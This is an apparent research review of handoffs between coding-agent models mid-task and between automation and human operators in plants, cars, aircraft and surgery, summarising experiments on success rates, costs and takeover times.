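With coding agents, experimenters can run the same task with and without a handoff. But if the handoff is set for step 40, runs that finish sooner never change models, and these tend to be on easier tasks. Comparing the remaining runs, which are on harder tasks, with a model's average over all tasks would make the handoff look worse than it was.

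Ganz and colleagues deal with this in two stages. They first sort 500 programming tasks into three groups by how long a fix should take: under 15 minutes, up to an hour, or longer. Within each group, they set switch points from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the starting model usually takes. Easy tasks therefore switch after fewer steps than hard ones, so the runs that finish before the switch don't come mainly from the easy group. They then compare only tasks that switched under all four of their methods for passing on the record, and recalculate each model's solo score on those tasks.

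The recalculated scores show that the second stage matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solves 60.7% of the tasks used to study switches from Haiku to the stronger Opus 4.7, but only 54.6% of those used to study switches from Opus to Haiku. The second set is evidently harder because it contains tasks that Opus had not finished by the switch point, whereas the first contains tasks that Haiku had not finished. This 6.1-point gap is almost twice the difference between the best and worst ways of passing on the record when Opus takes over.

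Later switches also tend to occur on harder tasks. In the Opus-first comparison, Haiku working alone solves 62.5% of the tasks with early switches and 48.6% of those with late ones. When Haiku takes over with the full log, it improves on its solo score for the same tasks by 6.5 points after early switches and 14.5 after late ones. Its raw score still falls from 69.0% to 63.1%, which makes waiting look harmful if task difficulty is ignored.

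A task that is hard for the predecessor isn't necessarily hard for the successor. When GPT-5.6 Luna is the predecessor, the tasks it hands over late are harder for it than those it hands over early. Working alone, it scores 55.4% on the late-switch tasks and 63.2% on the early ones, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 84% on both. A long run by Luna is therefore mainly a sign that the task is hard for Luna.

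Ganz and colleagues fixed the switch points in advance, so their results measure the effect of a handoff at a typical moment in a task that is still running. Users who change models because the first one is visibly stuck will pass on different and probably worse states, even at the same step of the same tasks.

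## How well do people take over from machines?

A person who takes over from a machine is often out of practice, because the machine has been doing the routine work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator mostly has to step in when something is wrong.

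An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Smooth control takes fine timing, a skill that fades without use. A formerly skilled operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when it fails. It is then hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

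Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm can't do that. Operators therefore inherit a state that is unfamiliar because they lack practice, and they have no time to work out what is happening. The automatic controller can also make the state worse by compensating for a developing fault, which keeps the readings normal until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

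Asking the operator to watch the controller doesn't solve the problem. According to laboratory research cited by Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

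This argument drew on experience and earlier research, not a new experiment, and it doesn't imply that automation raises total error. Suppose a plant has ten faults a month and its operators mishandle 2% of them, an average of 0.2 a month. If automation cuts the faults to one a month and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10%, the average falls to 0.1, even though they are five times as likely to mishandle each fault.

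Some recent evidence suggests that skills do fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

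### Losing track of the situation

Even a skilled operator can be slow to take over after watching a machine work for a short time. Psychologists attribute much of this delay to a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task and anticipating what will happen next.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helps with decisions by applying stored rules, and varied how much control the person kept. When the program failed, people decided more slowly in the conditions where their situation awareness had been low. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out what to do to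 passively receiving the program's answer. The experiment was too short for skills to fade, as they can over years of disuse, so it points to a separate problem.

Endsley later explained that people in the automated conditions had taken in the basic data about as well as the others but had a poorer understanding of what it meant. Showing the successor more data during a handoff may therefore not supply the missing understanding.

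A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), compared several ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. While the computer worked, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions, but after it failed, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves.

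### How long drivers take

Most experiments on people taking over from machines now involve cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver may do something else but must take over when asked. The time budget is the interval between that request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, such as an obstacle or the end of a lane.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event that called for action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds.

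The table gives the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found when they compared conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
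| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer experiments each. There is stronger evidence that people do better on a second attempt, which supports Bainbridge's point about practice. A single earlier takeover saved about a second, more than a third of the overall mean time. Real drivers may go months between requests, so they would probably perform more like people on their first attempt in an experiment.

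A long takeover time doesn't always mean that the driver was unable to act sooner. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and most people won't rush when they have a minute. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. A car that allowed only the average takeover time would give many drivers too little, and the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Times also varied much more between drivers in conditions with longer averages, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

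Nearly all of these 129 experiments used simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the mean from the experiments. The drivers, the situations and the definition of a takeover may all have differed, so neither figure is a general human reaction time.

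### Reaction time and the driving that follows

A driver can have their hands on the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, tested this idea with 89 drivers in a simulator at the carmaker Daimler. The drivers did a visually demanding task while the car followed another vehicle along a motorway. They first practised with two easy takeovers. Then the vehicle ahead swerved at the last moment to reveal a broken-down car, while traffic blocked the next lane. The automation began to brake gently, which left between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds before a crash if the driver did nothing.

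The researchers grouped the drivers by how they divided their gaze between the road and the task. Drivers with the riskiest pattern reacted late and more often responded inappropriately, but they were ready to use the controls as quickly as everyone else. The researchers didn't assign the gaze patterns, so drivers who rarely looked up may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they usually drive.

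In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues assigned the distractions at random. While the car drove itself, each of the 79 drivers wrote emails, read news or watched a video, except for 11 who did nothing. After about 12 minutes of automated driving, the car reached a curve with faded lane markings and asked the driver to take over within 4 seconds. As soon as the automation switched off, a 10-second gust of wind pushed the car to the left.

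The groups did not differ significantly in how soon the drivers put their hands on the wheel. But in the 10 seconds after taking over, the news readers averaged 0.28 metres from the centre of the lane and the video watchers 0.29 metres, compared with 0.20 metres for the drivers without a task. The extra 8 or 9 centimetres is small in a motorway lane, and nobody had an accident.

In the other results, driving did not consistently get worse with more distraction. The email writers did not differ significantly from the undistracted drivers, although people rated email the most distracting of the three tasks and video the least. Writing email may have kept drivers more alert than watching video did. With only 11 undistracted drivers, the experiment could also have missed small or medium effects, so the equal times to reach the wheel are weak evidence that distraction doesn't affect how quickly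 drivers reach it.

In a later takeover in the same drive, watching the road let some undistracted drivers choose when to take over, while it was still easy. The car slowed down roughly a kilometre before its lane ended. Four of the 11 undistracted drivers took over before the car asked them to, compared with none of the news readers and only 5% of the video watchers. On average, the undistracted group took over 414 metres before the end of the lane, compared with 154 metres for the news readers and 162 for the video watchers.

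In a third simulator experiment by the same group, 95 drivers read or proofread a text on a tablet and faced more urgent situations. Holding the tablet made them slower and their driving afterwards worse. Proofreading, the more demanding task, had the same effects when they had to steer around something, but hardly any effect when they had to brake. The researchers suggest that drivers who are absorbed in a task brake spontaneously to gain time. Braking requires less knowledge of the surroundings than changing lanes, so a poorly informed successor can do it reasonably safely unless another car is close behind.

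All the drivers in the email, news and video experiment had been using automation, so it measured the effect of distraction and not of the handoff itself. Measuring the handoff's effect requires a comparison with people who had been driving all along. Zeeb and colleagues cite such a comparison by Damböck and colleagues (2012), who gave drivers a demanding visual task before asking them to take over. With 6 to 8 seconds' notice, these drivers drove no differently from people who had been driving manually. Much of the harm from a takeover may therefore come from lack of time, at least on a motorway in a simulator.

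People also differ in how well they use the time. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* reports an emergency experiment in which drivers' perception, decisions and control of the car recovered gradually, and at different speeds in different people. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, working memory was the main predictor of avoiding a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. The working memory result fits Bainbridge's claim that operators rely on a mental picture of the current situation. But drivers who were better at suppressing impulses had more collisions, which her claim doesn't explain.

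### How much extra time to allow

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how long the time budget should be. They divide it into the driver's takeover time and a buffer, the time between the driver's first deliberate action and the automation's limit. Across ten studies that recommended a budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car would have to detect the need for a takeover about 288 metres before the automation reaches its limit.

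Liang and colleagues obtained the six-second figure by subtracting each study's takeover time from the budget it recommended, so it is not a measurement of how long people take to recover. Researchers can normally recommend only a budget they tested. One study compared 4 and 8 seconds and recommended 8, which implies a buffer of 5.2 seconds. If it had also tested 6 seconds and found that adequate, the buffer would have been shorter. The implied buffers in the ten studies range from about 4 to 12 seconds.

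A more direct experiment in the review tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions down to the researchers' target. A stricter target or a harder manoeuvre might require a longer buffer.

According to Liang and colleagues, results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees no reason for a very early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues recommend that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer to suit the situation. This is still a proposal, and it depends on predicting the slow drivers correctly.

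### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, describes in detail what the crew inherited when the autopilot disconnected.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, near storms. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05, after ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. Because the airspeed readings no longer agreed, the flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft began to roll right, and the co-pilot flying had to correct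 it by hand.

The state the crew inherited was unfamiliar and opaque but not yet bad. The aircraft was still flying almost normally, and the ice affected the speed readings for about a minute at most. Keeping the nose at a suitable angle and the thrust steady would have been enough. Crews had kept control in the similar incidents that the BEA examined. But neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The computers had detected inconsistent speed readings, but no cockpit message clearly indicated this.

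The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. When the captain came back, a little over a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

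The captain therefore returned to a much worse state than the one the autopilot had left. He had not seen the climb that caused the stall, and the clearest sign of the stall had just disappeared. The recording ended at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The accident is close to what Bainbridge described, but one accident can't show how often such takeovers fail. It also doesn't show that keeping the autopilot on would have been safer, since the autopilot could not work properly without reliable airspeeds. A successor with the relevant practice, or a clear message about what had failed, might have helped.

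### Autopilot in the last second before a crash

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. In June 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

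That is much shorter than the average takeover time in the driving experiments. A driver who waited for automatic control to end before acting would have had almost no chance of avoiding the crash. But the finding doesn't show that giving up control caused the crashes, because by then the car was already about to hit something. It also doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could deny responsibility, as some commentators claimed, because an average can't be used to tell why control ended in any particular crash.

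Where there was video, the NHTSA found that the emergency scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. The drivers had more than the last second to react, but they had to notice the danger without being told to take over. If Bainbridge is right about watching a reliable machine, many people will fail to do this. We can't tell how many from the 16 cases, because they leave out drivers who noticed in time and braked.

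In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added stronger warnings and checks on driver attention. The NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. The agency then opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, partly because crashes had continued in cars with the update.

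### When one anaesthetist replaces another

Operations are a better test than accidents or driving experiments of whether changing the person in charge is harmful in itself, because one anaesthetist sometimes hands a patient over to another and leaves. Two large studies of this practice reached different conclusions.

Jones and colleagues (2018, *JAMA*) studied the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. A complete handover took place in 5,941 of the operations, or 1.9%. Within 30 days, 44% of the patients with a handover had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. After adjustment for recorded differences between the patients and operations, the gap was 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1). The adjusted gap in deaths alone was 1.2 points.

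The HandiCAP trial, which Meersch and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2022, randomly assigned 1,817 patients in 12 German centres to have a handover or not. All had serious existing illness and were having operations expected to last at least two hours. The same kind of combined outcome occurred in 268 of 891 patients (30%) with a handover and 284 of 881 (33%) without one. The difference was 2.5 percentage points in favour of handovers, with a confidence interval from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes to 1.9 points more. The trial therefore doesn't show that handovers help, but an increase in bad outcomes as large as the Canadian estimate would be hard to reconcile with it.

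The most likely explanation is that the Canadian patients who had handovers were already at higher risk. An operation that runs into trouble takes longer and is more likely to continue past the end of a shift, so handovers tend to happen in harder cases. Adjusting for recorded differences removed more than half of the original 15-point gap. Unrecorded differences, such as bleeding that had just begun to worry the surgeon, could account for much of the rest.

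The handovers may also have differed. Staff in the trial knew that researchers were studying their handovers and may have taken more care. In Ontario, where fewer than one operation in fifty had a complete handover, some may have been rushed or done late in the day. The two studies also covered different hospitals and patients. The trial can't rule out that rushed handovers in ordinary practice do harm, but it gives good reason to doubt that handovers caused the whole Canadian gap.

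The trial's result applies only partly to takeovers from machines. Two anaesthetists have similar training and regularly do the same work, so their cost-to-go from a given state is probably similar, and the handoff identity then predicts little change in total error. The newcomer can also question the departing anaesthetist and examine the patient before taking charge. The median time to the first handover was 144 minutes, in anaesthetics with a median length of 267 minutes. The trial assigned handovers at random, regardless of whether the patient was in trouble.

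A driver who is prompted to take over from an automated car has few of these advantages. The car may be handing over because it can't handle the situation, the driver can't ask it questions, and there may be only a few seconds to respond. A planned handoff is closer to the trial, for example when a car gives several minutes' notice that it will return control at a motorway exit. Even then, the driver may be less practised than the anaesthetist, who was probably doing the same job in another operating theatre an hour earlier.

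## Does a stronger model rescue a weaker model's unfinished work?

A stronger model usually rescues only part of a weaker model's unfinished work. When Ganz and colleagues had strong coding models take over a weaker model's half-finished repairs, the strong models solved more tasks than the weaker model did alone, but fewer than they did from a clean start.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex let the user change models in the middle of a task. In an escalation, the user starts with a cheap model and switches to a stronger one when the cheap model gets stuck. In a downshift, the strong model starts and a cheap one finishes. Ganz and colleagues tested both kinds of switch with two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported on GitHub, with tests that check each repair.

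They ran every task with each model alone, and then with a switch in each direction at seven different points. The edited files always stayed on disk. The successor also received one of four things:

- the full log of the earlier steps, with no message to announce that the model had changed
- a summary written by the predecessor
- a summary that the successor wrote itself after reading the log
- only a note that an earlier agent had worked on the task and that its changes were still in place

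That makes 58 set-ups for each pair of models, and 58,000 runs in all. Ganz and colleagues also calculated the result of a restart, where the stronger model discards both the files and the log.

### Continuing or restarting

The table shows the escalation results, averaged over the seven switch points. The scores cover only tasks the weaker model had not finished by the switch. The step counts include only the stronger model's steps, not the earlier ones, which averaged about 47 for Haiku and 10 for Luna.

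| | Claude: solved | Cost per task | Opus's steps | GPT: solved | Cost per task | Sol's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | – | 58.7% | $0.06 | – |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 31 | 83.7% | $0.47 | 17 |
| Restart with stronger model | 79.2% | $0.90 | 31 | 83.7% | $0.51 | 17 |
| Files and full log | 69.2% | $1.61 | 27 | 67.5% | $0.36 | 7 |
| Files and weaker model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 24 | 68.8% | $0.27 | 8 |
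| Files and stronger model's summary | 69.6% | $0.98 | 20 | 68.8% | $0.43 | 9 |
| Files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 27 | 79.7% | $0.50 | 15 |

On a scale where 0% is the weaker model's solo score and 100% is the stronger model's, escalating to the stronger model with the full log reached 47% for Claude and 36% for GPT. Escalating therefore lowered the failure rate compared with leaving the weaker model in charge, but restarting with the stronger model would have lowered it further.

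For Claude, the restart was also cheaper, at $0.90 a task compared with $1.61. Even letting Haiku finish, ignoring its answer and running Opus from the beginning would have cost only $1.12. But for GPT, restarting costs about $15 more per 100 tasks than continuing from the full log and solves about 16 more of them, or roughly 93 cents for each extra task solved.

### Damage from the files and from the log

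The results make it possible to estimate how much of the loss comes with the files and how much with the log. For GPT, the success rate is 83.7% after a restart, 79.7% with only the inherited files, and 67.5% with the files and the log. The files therefore account for 4.0 points of the loss and the log for 12.2, about three-quarters of the total. For Claude, the rates are 79.2%, 72.4% and 69.2%, so the files account for 6.8 points and the log for 3.2. About two-thirds of that loss comes with the files. (This way of splitting the loss counts any harm that arises only from having both against the log.)

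The log's share is better established than the files' share. Ganz and colleagues estimated its uncertainty by resampling the tasks, and the 95% confidence interval is 1.3 to 5.0 points for Claude and 9.2 to 15.4 for GPT. They gave no interval for the files' share, and instead of running the restarts, they used scores from the stronger model's solo runs on the same tasks. That is fair on average, since a restarted model has no information from the earlier attempt. But each set-up had only one run per task, and the same solo runs serve as the comparison at all seven switch points, so averaging over those points does little to reduce the effect of chance in the solo runs.

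When Sol had the log or a summary of Luna's work, it finished in 7 to 9 steps and solved 67% to 69% of tasks. With only the files, it took 15 steps, almost as many as from a clean start, and solved nearly 80%. Sol may have relied on Luna's diagnosis of the bug and skipped checks it would otherwise have made. The step counts alone don't prove this, because inheriting useful work would also save steps.

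Opus took 27 steps both with the full log and with only the files, so it shows no such pattern. Haiku had usually worked for far more steps than Luna before the switch, so it may have left more faulty edits for its successor to find and undo. Not knowing who had done the earlier work explains little of Opus's loss. When Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had produced the preceding steps, its success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

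### Why the full log is expensive

A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed and cached. According to *prompt caching*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, each model has its own cache, so the first request after a switch must process the entire history again without cached text. Opus's later requests also include Haiku's long log. Each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much with the full log as with Haiku's summary. For Sol, the ratio was 1.6.

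Haiku's summary brought the cost of escalation down to $0.75, close to the $0.72 of using Opus from the start. But Opus alone solved 7.4 more tasks in every 100, so on average no form of escalation was a better choice than starting with Opus. On the hardest tasks, though, which would take an experienced engineer over an hour, escalation with a summary or with only the files cost less than Opus alone and recovered 65% to 74% of the gap. Only about 24 such tasks were available at each switch point, and Ganz and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

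Switching later recovered less of the gap. With the full log, the share recovered fell from 57% at the three earliest switch points to 39% at the four latest for Claude, and from 44% to 30% for GPT. Even the earliest switches came well into the task. On medium-difficulty tasks, Luna had already taken 8 steps by then, and its median run lasted only 11. The results therefore don't cover users who give up on the cheap model after two or three steps.

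### Restarting with a better idea of the task

Son and colleagues' SWE-Router makes this kind of early decision, restarting with a strong model if a cheap one begins badly. The discarded turns cost very little. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for $22.60 in total, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% for $391.30.

The first turns can still be useful because they give information about the task. A short bug report may describe a typo or a fault spanning several modules, and the cheap model's early searches and failed tests help tell which. Son and colleagues prove that reading this partial log can't make the choice of model worse if the router uses it optimally, since the router could always ignore it. But the theorem assumes the log is free, and a real router may use it badly.

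On SWE-bench, reading two turns of DeepSeek's log raised a measure of routing quality from 0.627 to 0.780, where 1 would mean Gemini's success rate at DeepSeek's cost. The researchers had kept only 100 of the SWE-bench tasks out of training. On a second set of tasks, reading the log made almost no difference with DeepSeek as the cheap model and made routing worse with GPT-5 mini.

A simpler rule is to let the small model finish and switch to the larger one only if it fails. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated this with recorded runs of two models on 466 tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash had up to two hours for each task, and the larger GLM-4.7 started from scratch if the repair failed the task's tests. This solved 73.4% of the tasks, compared with 71.2% for GLM-4.7 alone, and used 16.4% less computing time. However, the average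 task took about twice as long, 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6. The rule also requires tests that can show whether a repair is correct, which someone reporting a new bug often lacks.

Zhou and colleagues call their calculation conservative, because a real system could save money by reusing the small model's partial work. The results with Luna and Sol suggest that reuse could also lower the success rate.

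### Tasks where escalation works

Escalation does much better when the user reveals the requirements gradually. Ganz and colleagues tested this on 535 tasks from the Lost in Conversation benchmark, in which each message adds another requirement. Opus took over from Haiku after the first message, halfway through, or just before the last message. On average, escalation recovered 86% of the gap and cost 30% less than using Opus throughout, while a downshift recovered only 31%. Only the successor receives the complete task, so it helps if the successor is stronger.

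On the programming tasks in this set, Opus recovered 85% of the gap when it took over after the first message, but 56% when it answered only the last message. By then the conversation contained several rounds of Haiku's code, so the late handoff was closer to the situation in SWE-bench.

In a test with 200 difficult web-search questions, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap after taking over from Luna. A search leaves behind pages and notes, and a poor one may waste time without damaging anything. But escalation cost more than using Sol alone, and more than abandoning Luna's search and starting again. Sol inherited an average of 23 search steps, which reduced its own steps only from 33.4 to 30.4. In both tests, the full log was handed over, so summaries might have made escalation cheaper.

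*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) reports a clearer success in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, starts each task. A program adds up signs of trouble, such as invalid actions and uncertain choices, and hands the rest of the task to Qwen3.6-27B when the total gets too high. The small model alone solved 48 of 274 tasks, and the large model alone solved 163. Together they solved 159, using about 12% less compute than the large model alone if each call is weighted by the model's size. The handoffs rescued 113 tasks that the small model would have failed and lost 2 that it would have solved.

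In one task, the small model had to put a clean ladle on a table, but it kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. The larger model took over after nine actions and finished in six more. The small model had wasted time but done no damage, because the ladle could always be picked up again. In the earlier theory's terms, the recoverability constant is small, since a wrong action adds only a few steps to the successor's work. The larger model also saw at most 4,000 characters of past actions and results, and none of the small model's reasoning.

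Even here, continuing wasn't automatically better than restarting. Lei and Huang built a version of Son and colleagues' router for ALFWorld. It solved 115 tasks when the large model restarted and 106 when the large model continued from the current state. Continuing did better than restarting only after they chose a new threshold for handing over. It then solved 147 tasks, at a slightly higher cost.

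They also varied the timing of the handoff on 75 tasks that the small model had failed and the large one had solved when it worked from the start. Another AI model read each failed run and recommended when to switch. The exact step made little difference, but switching later didn't help. The large model solved 52 of the tasks from the recommended point, 56 from three actions earlier and 47 from three actions later.

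### When the stronger model goes first

In a downshift, the log helps the weaker successor, although it hurts a stronger one in the other direction. The table shows Ganz and colleagues' results for SWE-bench Verified. The solo scores differ from those in the first table because the two handoff directions cover different tasks.

| | Claude: solved | Cost per task | GPT: solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
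| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | $0.41 | 63.6% | $0.05 |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | $0.85 | 85.8% | $0.47 |
| Files and full log | 65.6% | $0.51 | 81.0% | $0.41 |
| Files and stronger model's summary | 66.8% | $0.52 | 79.8% | $0.43 |
| Files and weaker model's summary | 63.7% | $0.53 | 80.4% | $0.42 |
| Files only | 60.9% | $0.59 | 75.4% | $0.43 |

Removing the log lowered the success rate by 4.7 points for Haiku and 5.6 for Luna. With only the files, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the handoff as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as with Sol's. The extra steps probably went into rediscovering what the stronger model had already learned. Haiku solved 72.8% of the easiest tasks when it inherited only Opus's files, slightly less than the roughly 75% it solved alone.

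With the full log, Haiku recovered 50% of the gap between its own score and Opus's, hardly more than the 47% Opus recovered in the opposite direction. For Claude, then, the main advantage of a downshift is price, $0.51 a task instead of $1.61. Luna recovered 79% of the gap but kept only 14% of the possible savings, largely because Sol had already done most of the work. On medium tasks, the earliest switch came after 10 of Sol's steps, and Sol's median run was 15 steps.

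In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions over a wider range of switch points. They replayed a recorded run up to a chosen fraction of its length and then let another model continue, so every switch point was tested on the same tasks. The weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, can run on a workstation. Alone, it solved 29.2% of the 113 long programming tasks in DeepSWE. The table shows how often each combination succeeded when the switch came after 30% or 75% of the first model's run.

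| Stronger model | Alone | Takes over from Qwen at 30% | Takes over from Qwen at 75% | Hands over to Qwen at 30% | Hands over to Qwen at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.5% | 62.0% | 50.4% | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.1% | 62.8% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 56.6% | 67.3% |

In the escalations in this table, the stronger model received Qwen's log as a file it could search. Putting the whole log into the conversation usually gave worse results. Kimi K3, for example, solved only 47.8% of tasks when it took over at 30% with the log in the conversation. With either method, every stronger model did worse when it took over at 75% than at 30%, both on DeepSWE and on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench. Between those two points, the Terminal-Bench results followed a less regular pattern.

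When Kimi K3 handed over to Qwen at 45%, the pair solved 72.6% of the DeepSWE tasks, one task fewer than Kimi K3 alone (73.5%). The cost was 61.5% lower, although this counts Qwen's computing time as free. The 45% point was also the most favourable of the six that Li and colleagues tried, and small differences between their scores mean little, since GLM-5.3's solo score on DeepSWE is 61.1% in one table and 69.0% in another. But the rise from Qwen's solo score of 29.2% to 72.6% is too large to be due to chance. Qwen could finish many tasks that it could not do alone once Kimi K3 had done the first part.

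### Recognising when the work is ready

To find out what makes a handoff to a weaker model succeed, Li and colleagues looked at tasks that Qwen failed from one saved point but solved from the next, and examined what the stronger model had done in between. Successful handoffs tended to share three signs:

1. A substantial piece of the work exists, such as a program that runs. A plan isn't enough.
2. The stronger model has run, tested or inspected it and seen the result.
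3. The remaining work is narrow, for example fixing one known fault or checking the output.

Inherited work can be useful before it is correct. In one task, the agent had to write a compressed file that a given program could unpack. GLM-5.3's first version made the program crash, and Qwen could not finish from there. GLM-5.3 then traced the fault to how the encoder handled a number's sign and to part of the encoder's arithmetic. The encoder still didn't work when Qwen took over the second time, but Qwen used this diagnosis to rewrite it and passed the test.

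Telling the stronger models about these signs and asking them to hand over at the right time didn't work well. Kimi K3 never handed over, and GLM-5.3 did so on only 6 of the 113 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol always handed over, but the average cost fell only from $5.32 to $3.75, and the success rate fell from 68.1% to 62.8%.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate detector, AgentBaton, to read the log after every turn and decide whether the work is ready. They collected 4,000 runs by strong models and had OpenAI's Codex mark the earliest point in each run where all three signs were present. They then trained a two-billion-parameter model to reproduce those judgements, and it usually makes each one in about a third of a second. Codex marked the points by reading the finished logs, without evidence of whether a weaker model could continue from them.

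Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, the detector cut costs by 65.9% on average. In 12 of the 22 cases, the success rate rose, or fell by less than 5% of its original value. In the other 10 it fell further. For example, it dropped from 68.1% to 60.2% when GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to Qwen on DeepSWE. The best results came when the successor was more capable. Claude Opus 5 followed by GPT-5.6 Luna solved 76.1% of the DeepSWE tasks, more than either Opus (67.3%) or Luna (60.2%) alone.

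Much of the benefit seems to come from handing over at roughly the right stage. With Kimi K3 and Qwen on DeepSWE, the detector gave 72.6%, while switching every run at the detector's average switch point, measured as a fraction of the run, gave slightly more, 74.3%. But that rule can't be applied during a live run, because the run's total length isn't known until it ends. Switching after a fixed number of turns, which doesn't depend on the total length, gave 69.9%.

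The strong model can also use a small, cheap model without giving up control. In the system that *Delegent* (2026) describes, the strong model plans the task, gives the small model some of the searching and coding, decides whether to believe the results, and writes the final repair itself. No model has to continue another's unfinished run, although the strong model still has to judge work it didn't do.

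## Does the record of earlier work help or mislead the successor?

A record of earlier work usually saves the successor effort, but it can lead to a worse result. KC and Budathoki provide the clearest evidence that records help. They measured handoff debt, the extra work of rediscovery, on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

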